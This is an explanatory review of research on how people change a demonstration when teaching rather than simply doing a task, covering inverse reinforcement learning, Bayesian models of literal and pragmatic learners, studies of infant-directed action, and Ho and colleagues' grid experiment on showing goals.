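# Showing versus doing: how people change a demonstration when they know a learner is watching

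## Doing a task and showing it

A person leaving the house ties a shoe quickly and without extra movement. When teaching a child, they tie it slowly, exaggerate the motions, pause at certain steps and repeat some of them. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) starts from this contrast. Both ways of tying produce a knot, but the child can use the pauses and repetitions to work out which steps are essential and which are incidental.

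Doing a task means performing it efficiently for its result, without regard to any observer. Showing a task means performing it so that an observer learns from it. Some authors call doing "instrumental" or "literal" behaviour, and showing "pedagogical" or "communicative" demonstration. People who show a task usually still want it done. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes wants the shoes tied and wants her to learn. These aims can compete, because the clearest way to tie a shoe is rarely the fastest.

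Psychologists study the difference between doing a task and showing it because children and adults learn so much by watching. Roboticists study it because a person can often demonstrate a task to a machine more easily than program the machine to do it.

*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone cooking a chicken. Alone, the cook works as efficiently as possible while keeping raw meat away from other food. In front of a complete novice, the cook makes sure the novice sees the hand-washing, to signal that raw chicken must not touch the other ingredients. The trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one demonstration. For example, the cook has raw chicken on the board and cuts it, then has dirty hands and goes to the tap, and so on until dinner. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of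 each possible action. A reward function defines the task by giving each situation a number for how good or bad it is. Here a cooked dinner would get a high number and a salad with chicken juice on it a very low one. The novice sees only the trajectory, but needs something closer to the reward function to cook safely in a different kitchen.

### Two ways to learn from a demonstration

Machines that learn from demonstrations mostly use either behaviour cloning or inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents behaviour cloning as supervised learning. Engineers collect pairs of situations and expert actions, choose a model such as a neural network, and adjust it until its predicted actions match the expert's as closely as possible. The trained model is the machine's policy, and nothing in the procedure represents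 what the expert was trying to achieve. In IRL, the machine infers the reward function from the expert's behaviour, then works out its own policy for earning that reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) dates cloning to the late 1980s and IRL to 2000, and describes cloning as learning "how" an expert acts and IRL as learning "why".

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a robot that must cross a city quickly and has some example routes from an expert driver. Cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. Small errors make this worse, because each one can take the robot further into situations the demonstrations did not cover. With IRL, the robot could learn that the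 expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and look for such roads anywhere.

One difficulty with IRL is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every fast road in the example routes also has few stop signs, the learner cannot tell from the routes which of the two the driver cares about. More routes of the same kind will not help. A single trip down a fast road full of stop signs might, but a driver who only wants to get across town has no reason to make that trip.

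Both methods assume much the same thing about the demonstrator. In the textbook's words, the expert provides "optimal, or at least good, behavior", where good means good at the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, accept this assumption for a car that learns by observing human drivers, but point out that it may fail once the person knows that the robot needs to learn, because the person may then optimise for teaching rather than for the task.

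A robot that cloned the slow, exaggerated shoe-tying would always tie shoes that way. An IRL algorithm that doesn't model teaching would have to treat the odd movements as either valuable in themselves or mistakes by the demonstrator. Whether it then infers the wrong goal depends on the demonstration. If someone goes out of their way to cross a lawn to show that walking there is fine, the algorithm still gets correct evidence.

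### The noisily efficient demonstrator and the literal learner

To infer a reward function from behaviour, a learner needs a model of how rewards lead to actions. Perfect efficiency is a poor choice, because a single slip by the demonstrator would then rule out the true reward function altogether. The usual model allows for mistakes and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

P(action | situation, reward function) ∝ exp( Q(situation, action) / temperature )

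Q is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking this action now and acting as well as possible from then on, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities, one divides each action's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The temperature sets how often worse actions occur. The demonstrator almost always picks the best action when the temperature is near zero, and all actions become about equally likely when it is very high.

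Suppose the demonstrator can choose between two actions, one worth two points more than the other. The demonstrator picks the better action 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1, and 73% at 2.

Papers name this parameter inconsistently. Ho and colleagues called it an "inverse temperature" in 2016, although their formula divides by it, so it behaves as a temperature. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses the phrase in its usual sense, for a number that makes behaviour more efficient as it grows. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a "rationality coefficient" that plays the same role. The model itself, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality, is still standard. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback too, where a system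 infers a reward function from people's choices between its outputs.

A literal learner assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, and so takes the noisily efficient model at face value. It multiplies the probabilities of the single actions to get the probability of the whole trajectory under each candidate reward function, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | trajectory) = P(trajectory | reward function) × P(reward function) / (the same product, summed over all candidate reward functions)

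P(reward function) is the probability the learner assigns to each reward function before seeing the trajectory. Ho and colleagues give every candidate the same starting probability, so the learner can distinguish between them only by the trajectory.

Milli and Dragan have an example small enough to calculate by hand. A robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. Suppose that crossing forbidden grass loses two points, the temperature is 1, and the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely. In the model, someone who is just walking somewhere takes the pavement 88% of the time if the grass is forbidden and 50% of the time if it is allowed. A robot that sees the person take the pavement therefore becomes 64% confident that the grass is forbidden (0.88 divided by 0.88 + 0.50). If the person crosses the grass, the robot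 becomes 81% confident that it is allowed, and a second crossing raises this to about 95%.

So when the grass is fine, an ordinary walker leads this robot to favor the wrong answer half the time, despite making no mistake. A walker who wants the robot to know the grass is fine will cross it, perhaps twice. The second crossing doesn't bring the walker any closer to the goal, but it is useful evidence even for a learner that doesn't know it is being taught.

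### Teaching by example

The idea that a good demonstration rules out other interpretations comes from research on how people teach concepts. Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching the concept "even number" with either {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. A machine drawing three even numbers at random from a finite list, with replacement, would be exactly as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202 in that order. But nobody would teach with {2, 2, 2}, because the learner would conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

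Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the numbers range from 2 to 202, which includes 101 even numbers, and a learner considers only two concepts, "even number" and "the number 2", which seem equally plausible at first. Under "even number", any given sequence of three even numbers has a chance of about one in a million. Under "the number 2", the sequence 2, 2, 2 is certain and the sequence 2, 18, 202 is impossible. The learner is therefore almost sure of the wrong concept after 2, 2, 2 and sure of the right one after 2, 18, 202. How well an example teaches a concept depends on how badly it fits the rival concepts.

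The theory behind this comes from Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. In their model, the teacher favours examples that would give the learner a strong belief in the correct concept, and the learner interprets the examples knowing that the teacher chose them this way. They tested the model with the rectangle game, in which participants saw a rectangle on a board and picked points inside or outside it from which another person would have to guess the rectangle. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge. Points in these places rule out the most alternative rectangles. A learner needs six particular points to be certain of a rectangle if nobody chose the points to be helpful, but two well-chosen points support a strong guess if the learner knows that someone chose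 them well.

Another of their experiments tests that last condition on its own. The researchers gave 84 people three sample lines from a made-up category and asked how likely other lines were to belong to it. Some participants read that a previous participant had picked the samples in order to teach, and others read that the samples were random. Those who believed a teacher had picked the lines drew tighter boundaries around the category, whether or not this was true. This is good evidence that people learn from the choice of examples as well as from the examples themselves. But in a harder task about cause and effect, only participants who had first played the teacher made all four inferences the model predicts. Those who went straight to learning from a teacher made two.

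### Literal and pragmatic learners

In this literature, "pragmatic" usually describes a learner who reads actions as communication, a sense that comes from linguistics. If a friend says "I ate some of the pizza," the sentence could literally be true even if they ate all of it, but the listener expects some to be left because a helpful friend who had finished it would have said so. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, Bohn and Frank describe such inferences as resting on the assumption that speakers are cooperative and choose the most informative of the things they could have said. They note that, in principle, the same analysis covers communication without words.

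A pragmatic learner assumes that the demonstrator is showing, and treats the actions as chosen for its benefit. Milli and Dragan call such a machine a "pedagogic robot" and mention that others call it pragmatic. In the lawn example, a pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted to teach it, and knew the grass was fine, would have walked on the grass. In their idealised version, such a person always does, so one walk along the pavement makes the robot certain that the grass is off limits. That conclusion is correct if the person was teaching, but if they were only walking to the shops, the robot has become certain on very weak evidence, and the literal robot's 64% was more sensible.

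Ho and colleagues build these roles on one another, starting with an actor who ignores any audience. They then add an observer who assumes the actor is of that kind, a demonstrator who plans around what such an observer will conclude, and an observer who knows about the planning. The series could continue forever, but models of this type tend to get their predictive power from the first few steps. It must start with doing because an action, unlike a word, has no agreed meaning for a demonstrator to build on. A pause in the middle of tying a shoe can mean something only to a viewer who knows roughly how a person in a hurry would tie it.

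Experiments on showing need to establish what people change when they show a task instead of just doing it, and which learners benefit from the change. Ho and colleagues asked a version of both questions in 2016. The questions need separate evidence because a detour that makes the task clear to a person who suspects a lesson may not help an algorithm built to learn from efficient experts, or may teach it to take the detour.

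## Adults demonstrating to infants, and what infants learn

Infants cannot follow spoken instructions, so parents have to show them how things work. Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn (2002) tested whether mothers do this differently for infants than for adults. They filmed mothers demonstrating five unfamiliar objects. Some mothers demonstrated to their own infant, aged 6 to 8 or 11 to 13 months, and others to an adult they knew well, such as a husband or close friend. A card described two things each object could do, so that all the mothers would perform roughly the same actions. The researchers rated the videos on eight features.

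*Uncovering the Scope of Infant-Directed Action* (Przednowek, 2009) reports that the mothers who demonstrated to infants scored higher on six of the eight measures. They held the objects closer, made larger movements, repeated themselves more and broke their actions into simpler units. They were also more enthusiastic and more interactive, which included making eye contact and offering the object to the infant. The researchers called this way of moving "motionese", after "motherese", the slow, high-pitched and repetitive way adults speak to babies. It is also called infant-directed action.

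However, mothers did not move more slowly for infants, and their movements were not more punctuated (sharp and full of pauses). The researchers had expected both changes, and some later papers cite the study as if it had found more punctuated movements.

The lack of slowing is surprising, but one possible reason is that the best speed depends on the action. Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning*, describe a later study in which parents moved faster for infants when showing that an object rattles and slower when showing how to turn on a light switch. An average over several objects could hide such changes. Whatever the action, the parents in that study repeated it more for infants, performed it closer to them and showed its effect for longer.

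Przednowek also ran a similar study with 21 mothers and 21 fathers, who each demonstrated objects to their infant and to another adult. Mothers again made larger and more repetitive movements for infants. Fathers changed their speed, came closer and interacted more, but didn't significantly change the size or repetitiveness of their movements. This doesn't establish that fathers adapt less, because a real change can easily miss statistical significance in a group of 21, and Przednowek found few differences when comparing mothers and fathers directly.

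### Measuring the movements of adults

These studies depend on people's ratings of videos, and Rohlfing et al. (2022) point out that researchers have described infant-directed speech much more exactly than infant-directed action. Motion tracking measures movement more precisely, and two experiments used it on adults who believed another adult was learning from them.

In *Communicative intent modulates production and comprehension of actions and gestures*, Trujillo, Simanova and colleagues (2018) asked 40 adults to perform 31 everyday actions, such as pouring water into a glass, in front of a camera. The adults also mimed each action without touching the objects. They all believed that a young woman in the next room was watching through the camera. The researchers told half of them that she was learning their actions, and the other half that she was learning how the experiment was set up.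 They didn't ask anyone to be clear or expressive.

People who thought the woman was learning their actions moved their hands further, raised them higher and made more separate movements. They also took slightly longer and looked at the camera for an extra 4% of the recording. Their miming changed in the same ways, and also reached a higher peak speed. But the differences in movement were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation for the real actions. In a random pair of performances, one from each group, the hands would travel further in the one meant for a learner only about 56% of the time.

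The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between actions but not between people, even though each person took part in only one of the two settings. It therefore treated some 1,200 performances by 40 people as independent evidence. A few participants who always move expansively could explain part of the effect.

The researchers then showed 80 of the videos to 20 new participants, who judged whether each actor was performing for themselves or for the viewer. These observers relied mainly on whether the actor looked at the camera. Observers used the movements only when the actors' eyes were hidden, in a version shown to another group. The movements may be even harder to read than this suggests, because the researchers had favoured clips in which gaze and movement were typical of their setting.

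In *Distinct kinematic markers of demonstration and joint action coordination*, McEllin, Knoblich and Sebanz (2018) studied people teaching a specific skill. McEllin describes the procedure in detail in *Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action*. Twelve people learned four-note melodies on a xylophone projected onto a table. They played each melody alone, then for a student who stood opposite and had to repeat it. The teachers could not explain anything in words.

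A sensor on the mallet showed that the demonstrators lifted it higher between notes when they played for the student. The extra height doesn't change the melody, but it may make the separate strokes easier to follow. The experiment cannot show whether it helped, because no student learned from an ordinary performance. The demonstrators didn't slow down significantly, though McEllin cautions that 12 people may be too few to detect a change in speed.

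In another experiment, people who knew a melody played it in time with a partner who didn't. They also lifted the mallet higher, and they clearly slowed down. McEllin, Knoblich and Sebanz conclude that people have particular movement cues for coordinating with a partner but none unique to teaching.

McEllin showed 20 people computer-generated animations of a mallet, drawn as a moving dot, and asked whether each came from someone playing alone or someone teaching. They answered "teaching" more often when the strokes were higher. Another 20 people, who chose between playing alone and playing with a partner, took higher strokes as a sign of a partner. So observers seem to infer from height alone that a movement is partly for somebody else, but not whether that person is a student. They also used speed to distinguish teaching from playing with a partner.

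Dockendorff (2024), in *Sensorimotor Communication in Joint Action*, found that people who watched simple sliding movements could use changes in speed to predict a goal that came later in a sequence, often from the first of two steps. These experiments were about partners trying to coordinate, but a teacher might similarly use an early movement to show what the later ones are for.

### How infants respond to exaggerated movement

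Infants can tell the two styles of demonstration apart. Przednowek describes an experiment in which Brand and Shallcross (2008) showed infants two videos side by side, one of a mother demonstrating to an infant and one of a mother demonstrating to an adult. The infants looked longer at the infant-directed demonstration, even when the mothers' faces were blurred. Something in the movements of the arms and hands therefore holds infants' attention, whether or not smiles and eye contact also do.

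Sacheli and colleagues review studies in which infants aged 8 to 10 months explored objects more after an infant-directed demonstration, and infants and toddlers imitated such demonstrations more often.

An experiment by Meyer and colleagues (2023), described in the same review, may help explain why. The researchers showed 15-month-olds videos of someone repeating an action, such as stacking rings on a peg. The movements were all of normal height in one version, all unusually high in another, and a mix of the two in a third. The mixed version produced the strongest brain response of a type associated with attention, and infants with a stronger response tended to learn the action better.

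The version with only high movements didn't work best, as it should have if exaggeration were useful in itself. The researchers attribute this to surprise, which they measured as the negative logarithm of an event's probability. With logarithms to base 2, an event expected half the time carries 1 bit of surprise, and one expected one time in eight carries 3 bits. When every movement is high, infants soon expect high movements. In a mixture, they can't predict the next movement as well, so they keep watching.

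Parents appear to adjust this variation to the infant's progress. Fukuyama and colleagues (2015), also described in the review by Sacheli and colleagues, found that caregivers varied their movements more while the infant showed no sign of learning an action, and less once the infant succeeded.

In ordinary life, though, parents talk while they demonstrate. Schreiner et al. (2020), in *Infant-Directed Speech Facilitates Action Learning*, found that mothers' infant-directed speech predicted how well infants learned an action, even after accounting for the mothers' movements. They suggest that the speech directs infants' attention to the action and keeps it there. Some of the effect attributed to movement in studies of natural play may therefore come from speech.

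### The same action with and without an audience

None of this requires the infant to understand that someone is teaching. To test whether infants understand this, researchers need to keep the action the same and change only whether the demonstrator addresses the child. Ho and colleagues modelled the children in three earlier studies that did this, treating them as literal learners when the demonstrator ignored them and as pragmatic learners when the demonstrator addressed them.

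Butler and Markman (2012) worked with 3- and 4-year-olds. An experimenter called a wooden block a "blicket" and later tidied up a table that held the block and many paperclips. The block ended up on the paperclips, which stuck to it because it was magnetic. Some children saw the experimenter apparently drop the block and say "Oops!" Others saw the experimenter place it on the clips deliberately, without engaging them. A third group heard "Look, watch this" before the experimenter placed it there.

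The children then got their own blickets and paperclips, but these blickets were not magnetic, so the researchers could see how long a child would keep trying. The 4-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" explored the blickets more and tried more often to pick up paperclips than the other two groups. Whether the experimenter had dropped the block or placed it on purpose made no detectable difference. The 3-year-olds did not show this pattern.

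Ho and colleagues argue that a deliberate action teaches no more than an accident because of what the child thinks the experimenter is doing. Someone tidying up has no reason to put a block on paperclips, so a literal learner treats the placement as noise, much like a slip of the hand. The child still sees the clips stick, which is some evidence that blickets are magnetic. A pragmatic learner can also explain the placement, because a person who wants to show that blickets are magnetic has a good reason to put one on paperclips.

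A made-up example shows how much this can add. Suppose a child thinks that blickets are equally likely to be magnetic or not, and that clips would stick 90% of the time to a magnetic blicket and 10% of the time to an ordinary one, perhaps because of the tape on it. A literal learner who sees the clips stick becomes 90% sure that blickets are magnetic. A pragmatic learner also considers the teacher's choice of demonstration. Suppose a teacher would choose this one 80% of the time if blickets were magnetic and 20% of the time if they weren't. The choice then favours magnetism by 4 to 1, and the clips sticking favours it by 9 to 1. Together they favour it by 36 to 1, so the pragmatic learner is about 97% sure.

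Hernik and Csibra (2015) found a similar effect in infants. They showed infants videos in which a person briefly covered a banana with an upturned flower pot. A blue pot turned an unpeeled banana into a peeled one, and a pink pot made a peeled banana whole again. Later the infants saw each pot in use without seeing the banana beforehand. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so infants who had learned what the blue pot does should look longer when an unpeeled banana comes out from under it.

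The infants looked longer at the wrong result over several trials if the person in the original videos had addressed them, but only at first if the person had not. In another version, the person addressed the infants but the pots did nothing to the bananas, and the infants showed no detectable preference for either result. In Ho and colleagues' view, being addressed strengthens an inference the infant can already draw from what happens, and there is hardly any inference to strengthen when the pot does nothing.

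In an experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her head. Half the infants saw her do this while her hands held a blanket around her. The others saw her wearing the blanket with her hands free on the table. In both groups, she looked at some infants and called them by name before the demonstration, and did not interact with the others at all.

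When the woman had addressed the infants, more of them turned on the light with their own head if her hands had been free than if they had been occupied. When she had not addressed them, the researchers detected no difference. Someone who uses her head when both hands are free might have a reason to, but a literal learner can also conclude that she made an odd choice. If she is deliberately showing how to work the light and could easily have used a hand, she must think the head matters. If her hands are full, she uses her head because she has no free hand, so the infant can take her to be showing only that the light comes on, and use a hand.

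Ho and colleagues' model reproduces all three patterns, which is impressive given how different the tasks are. But they built it after the results were known and assumed that addressing a child switches the child from literal to pragmatic learning. The model shows that this assumption would explain the findings, but it can't rule out that addressing children changes something simpler.

### Natural pedagogy and attention

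The best-known explanation of why it matters to address a child is Csibra and Gergely's (2009) theory of natural pedagogy, which proposes that humans are adapted to teach and learn from one another by communication. In this theory, infants are sensitive to signals that someone is addressing them, such as eye contact, raised eyebrows or the sound of their own name. After such a signal, they expect to learn something that holds beyond the present situation. If someone addresses an infant and then peels a banana with a blue pot, the infant would expect to learn what blue pots do, as well as what happened to this banana.

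A simpler possibility is that eye contact and a familiar name make infants pay more attention, and that infants learn more from whatever they attend to. Much of the evidence on exaggerated movement fits this view. Surprise can hold an infant's attention even if the infant doesn't think about the demonstrator's intentions. McEllin describes work by Nagai and Rohlfing (2009), who found that infant-directed movements lead even a simple computer model of visual attention to select important parts of an action.

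Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is Ostension Any More Than Attention?*, used gaze following to test the rival explanations. Natural pedagogy predicts that infants will follow an adult's gaze to an object mainly after a signal such as eye contact. Six-month-olds did follow the adult's gaze after eye contact, but they also followed it when the adult had first looked down and shivered, though not when the adult had only looked down. Shivering attracts attention without addressing anyone, so attracting infants' attention seems to be enough to make them follow gaze.

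Another important result has failed to replicate. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) had reported that 9-month-olds remember what an object looks like when an adult communicates with them about it, and where it is when the adult only reaches for it. This would strongly support natural pedagogy, because an object's appearance is more useful than its location for learning about other objects of the same kind. Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues (2019) failed twice to repeat the finding, the second time after consulting one of the original researchers. The infants did look more at the adult's face when the adult communicated with them.

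These results count against a special early response to being addressed, but they don't settle what happened in the three studies above. Attention could explain the flower-pot results, since infants who watched more closely might remember the pots' effects for longer. It could also explain why 4-year-olds persisted with the blickets. The head-touch experiment is harder to explain this way, because even the woman who did not interact with the infants waited for a signal that the infant was watching before she acted. Also, if attention simply increased copying, addressing the infants should have made them use their heads more whether or not her hands were free. In the results that Ho and colleagues model, addressing them increased head use only when her hands were free, and head use fell when her hands were occupied. A defender of the attention view could reply that infants who watched more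 closely were more likely to notice what her hands were doing.

### Less exploration after teaching

A pragmatic learner also draws conclusions from what a teacher leaves out, so teaching can have drawbacks. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a new toy with several hidden functions. Some children first watched an adult who clearly knew the toy demonstrate one function, making it squeak. Others saw an adult who didn't seem to know the toy make it squeak by accident, or saw no demonstration. For another group, the knowledgeable adult began teaching in the same way but had to stop and leave just after the squeak.

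The children who had received the complete lesson played almost exclusively with the squeaker. Those in the other groups explored the toy more widely and so were more likely to discover what else it could do. The taught children reasonably but wrongly inferred that the toy did nothing else. A helpful teacher who knows a toy will show everything interesting about it, so if the teacher stops after the squeak, there is probably nothing else to find.

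The interrupted lesson is useful evidence in the dispute about attention because the adult addressed those children and drew their attention to the squeaker just as in the complete lesson, yet they kept exploring. They had no reason to think that the adult had finished. The interruption might also have distracted them from the squeaker, but a second experiment makes that less likely to explain the whole pattern. Children explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child about the toy, but not after watching an adult teach another adult. A lesson for another child should include whatever a child needs to learn, while a lesson for an adult might leave out things the adult already knows.

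## Showing which of three goals is meant

A child who stops exploring a toy after one squeak is relying on an idea of what a good teacher would have shown. In 2016, Ho and colleagues turned this idea into a formula that predicts which demonstration a person will choose when showing a task. They first tested it on a very simple task, walking to one of three places on a grid. An online copy of the paper is dated 2026, but it describes the original experiments.

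Sixty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and the researchers analysed the results of 59. At first, everyone had to find the reward without being told which of three possible goals held it. After that, the instructions gave the right goal on every trial. People in the Do group read "The reward is at location X", with the goal's symbol in place of X, and earned a bonus for reaching correct goals. People in the Show group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X". Their bonus depended on how well a randomly matched partner did after seeing their moves. The partner did not know where the reward was. Everyone completed nine trials, three for each goal, in the same order.

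### Why one route is clearer than another

The three goals were marked &, # and %. The # was in the lower right of the grid. The routes the paper describes are consistent with the player starting in the middle, with & in the upper right corner and % in the lower left.

A player heading for the upper right goal can go right and then up, or up and then right, in the same number of steps. Going up first is clearer because it makes sense only for that goal, while a player who starts by going right could also be heading for the lower right goal. For the lower left goal, going left and then down is clearer, because a player who starts by going down might be heading for the lower right goal instead.

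The lower right goal has no such route, because going right first is also a good start towards the upper right goal, and going down first is also a good start towards the lower left one.

### From doing to showing

The noisily efficient model gives the probability of every trajectory given each possible goal. A literal learner who sees a trajectory uses these probabilities and Bayes' rule to work out how likely each goal is.

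A demonstrator who is showing has the opposite problem. They know the goal and have to choose a trajectory, so they compare what the learner would believe after each one:

P(showing this trajectory | true goal) = belief(true goal | trajectory)^α / (the same power, summed over all candidate trajectories)

Here, belief(true goal | trajectory) is the probability that the literal learner assigns to the true goal after seeing the trajectory. α (alpha) sets how strongly the demonstrator favours clear trajectories. When α is 0, they pick at random from the candidates. When α is 1, the probability that they pick a trajectory is proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the true goal. When α is very large, they almost always pick the clearest trajectory.

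A player could wander around the grid forever, but the list of candidate trajectories has to be finite, so Ho and colleagues include only those that are no longer than a set maximum and have more than a set minimum probability under at least one goal. The same calculation works for any set of reward functions, of which a goal is the simple case where only one place has a reward.

The formula for showing includes only the learner's belief, so a demonstrator who follows it doesn't care how long the route is, or even whether it ends at the right goal, unless this affects what the learner believes. That is reasonable here, because people in the Show group earned their bonus only through their partner, but it would poorly describe a father who is teaching his child to tie shoes and also wants them tied. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) proposes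 a later model in which the demonstrator also values the task's own rewards.

### A worked example with two goals

The appendix to the 2016 paper has a smaller example, on a grid three squares wide and two high. A player starts in the middle of the bottom row, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. The outer route to X goes left and then up, and the inner route goes up and then left. Y also has an outer and an inner route, and the example includes only these four routes.

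The probabilities in this table are made up for illustration. The last row follows from them by Bayes' rule if the learner initially considers both goals equally likely.

| | Outer route to X | Inner route to X | Inner route to Y | Outer route to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if X is the goal | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Probability if Y is the goal | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Learner's belief in X | 0.957 | 0.849 | 0.151 | 0.043 |

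A player who wants X and is only doing the task is equally likely to take either route to X. But a player who wants Y is more likely to end up at X by the inner route, because going up is a sensible way to start towards Y and a single slip then leads to X, whereas the outer route starts with a step away from Y. The learner's belief in X is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.02), or 0.957, after the outer route, and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.08), or 0.849, after the inner one.

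Suppose that α is 10. Then 0.957 to the tenth power is about 0.65, 0.849 to the tenth power is about 0.19, and the values for the two routes to Y are practically zero. A demonstrator who is showing therefore takes the outer route about 77% of the time. The small difference between 0.02 and 0.08, which concerns a goal this player doesn't have, turns indifference into a clear preference for the outer route.

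The size of the preference depends heavily on α. When α is 20, the demonstrator in this example takes the outer route 92% of the time. When it is 1, they take the outer route 48% of the time and the inner route 42%. The other 10% of the time they walk to the wrong goal, because even a trip to Y leaves the learner with some belief in X. Ho and colleagues used an α of 1 to illustrate the model's predictions for the three-goal grid and showed only the two most probable trajectories in each case, so their predictions indicate which route people should favour but not by how much.

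The appendix proves that the direction of the preference doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Let a and b be the probabilities of the outer and inner routes to X when X is the goal, and let d and c be the probabilities of the same two routes when Y is the goal. The proof needs a to be at least as large as b, and c to be larger than d. Then ac > bd. Adding ab to both sides gives a(b + c) > b(a + d), which rearranges to

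a / (a + d) > b / (b + c)

The left side is the learner's belief in X after the outer route, and the right side is that belief after the inner route. The outer route is therefore always the better demonstration, so any demonstrator with α above zero will favour it.

Oddly, the model's learner still isn't sure that X was the goal after watching the player arrive there, because a noisy player might have ended up there by mistake. A human partner would probably take the last square as the answer, so both routes would teach equally well. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a goal is enough to show where it is, and treat it as notable that people favoured the clearer routes anyway.

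### Which routes people took

The researchers counted how often people entered the upper right goal from the left and the lower left goal from above, which are the last steps of the clearer routes. People in the Show group did this in 61% of trials (an average of 1.82 out of three trials for each goal), compared with 35% (an average of 1.05) in the Do group. The difference is statistically significant.

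People in both groups also took the clearer route more often to the lower left goal (an average of 1.73 times out of 3) than to the upper right one (1.15). A habit of moving sideways first would explain this, because the clearer route to the lower left starts with a sideways move and the clearer route to the upper right starts with an upward one. Everyone saw the goals in the same order, so order might also have contributed. Neither possibility affects the comparison between the groups, and the researchers did not detect a difference between the two goals in the effect of showing.

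A more serious problem is that the Do group scored well below chance, if the goals were in the corners and the player started in the middle. A player who chose at random between equally good steps would then enter from the clearer side half the time, and so score 1.5 out of 3. The model assumes that people who are only doing the task are indifferent between the routes, but the Do group therefore favoured the ambiguous ones. Ho and colleagues do not explain why.

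The request to show might simply have made people vary their routes more, which alone would have raised their score from 1.05 towards 1.5. Only a score above 1.5 would clearly indicate that people favoured informative routes. The Show group scored 1.82 with a standard error of 0.17, which is slightly less than two standard errors above 1.5. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people take different routes when showing a goal, but weaker evidence that they do so for the reason in the model.

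The instructions in the grid experiment also told people to show their partner the goal. The experiment therefore can't establish how much people would change their routes if they knew someone was watching but had no such instruction. In the study by Trujillo and colleagues, nobody asked the participants to be clear, and the changes in their movements were small.

Ho and colleagues (2020) give a reason to expect showing and doing to differ only slightly in tasks like this one. If the learner has to do exactly what the demonstrator did, the best way to show the task is to do it. Demonstrators have more reason to change their behaviour when they can teach something that will also be useful elsewhere, such as what the cook's novice needs to know in a different kitchen.

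### Swerving

The model predicts no difference between the groups for the lower right goal. But the researchers noticed that more people in the Show group seemed to "swerve" on the way there, for example by going right, down, right and down again. They defined a swerving route as one that changes direction more than once. Out of three trials, people in the Show group took such a route 0.83 times on average and people in the Do group 0.26 times. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but this is weaker evidence than usual because the researchers tested the pattern on the same data in which they noticed it.

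A peer reviewer of Ho and colleagues' paper suspected that the doing model already makes swerving routes common. A calculation supports this. There are six efficient routes to a goal two squares across and two squares down, and four of them change direction more than once. A player who chooses at random between equally good steps takes one of those four half the time, or an average of 1.5 times in three trials. People in both groups swerved much less than that. People who are just walking somewhere on a grid seem to prefer to turn only once, even when more turns add no steps, and the noisily efficient doing model doesn't include this preference.

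Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal that they were moving "directly" towards the goal. Comparing the routes after two steps makes this more precise. After two steps right, the player is equally close to the upper right and lower right goals. After one step right and one step down, the player is closest to the lower right goal. Swerving therefore reveals the goal one step earlier than a route with a single turn. The formula does not account for this, because it includes only what the learner believes at the end.

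Roboticists call a movement legible if it reveals its goal early to an observer who doesn't know it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found in experiments that the two can conflict. On the grid, most people would probably expect a route with one turn, but a swerving route makes the lower right goal clear sooner.

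A simulation in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) produced similar routes. An agent designed to be legible usually walked to whichever wall next to its goal best distinguished that goal from the others, then followed the wall. This resembles going up first and then right to reach the upper right corner. For one goal, the agent walked down the middle of the grid to avoid approaching the other goals, much as a swerving player stays away from the other two corners.

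A reviewer asked whether the partners in Ho and colleagues' experiment did better after seeing the clearer routes, but the published paper doesn't report how the partners did in this task. There is some evidence from robots that legible movement is useful to people. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a 2015 experiment by Dragan and colleagues in which people had to act on their prediction of a robot arm's goal. When the arm moved legibly, the interaction was more fluent and people found the robot easier to interpret. However, an early clue was more useful to these people than it would be to a partner who sees the whole route before choosing.

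### Why the model predicts looping

If extra steps carry almost no penalty, the model also predicts that a demonstrator will sometimes walk in circles, which Ho and colleagues call looping. A literal learner treats every step as new evidence. If a step is four times as likely when the goal is X as when it is Y, seeing it multiplies the odds of X over Y by four. Repeating the step multiplies them by four again, so the demonstrator has a reason to go back and take it again.

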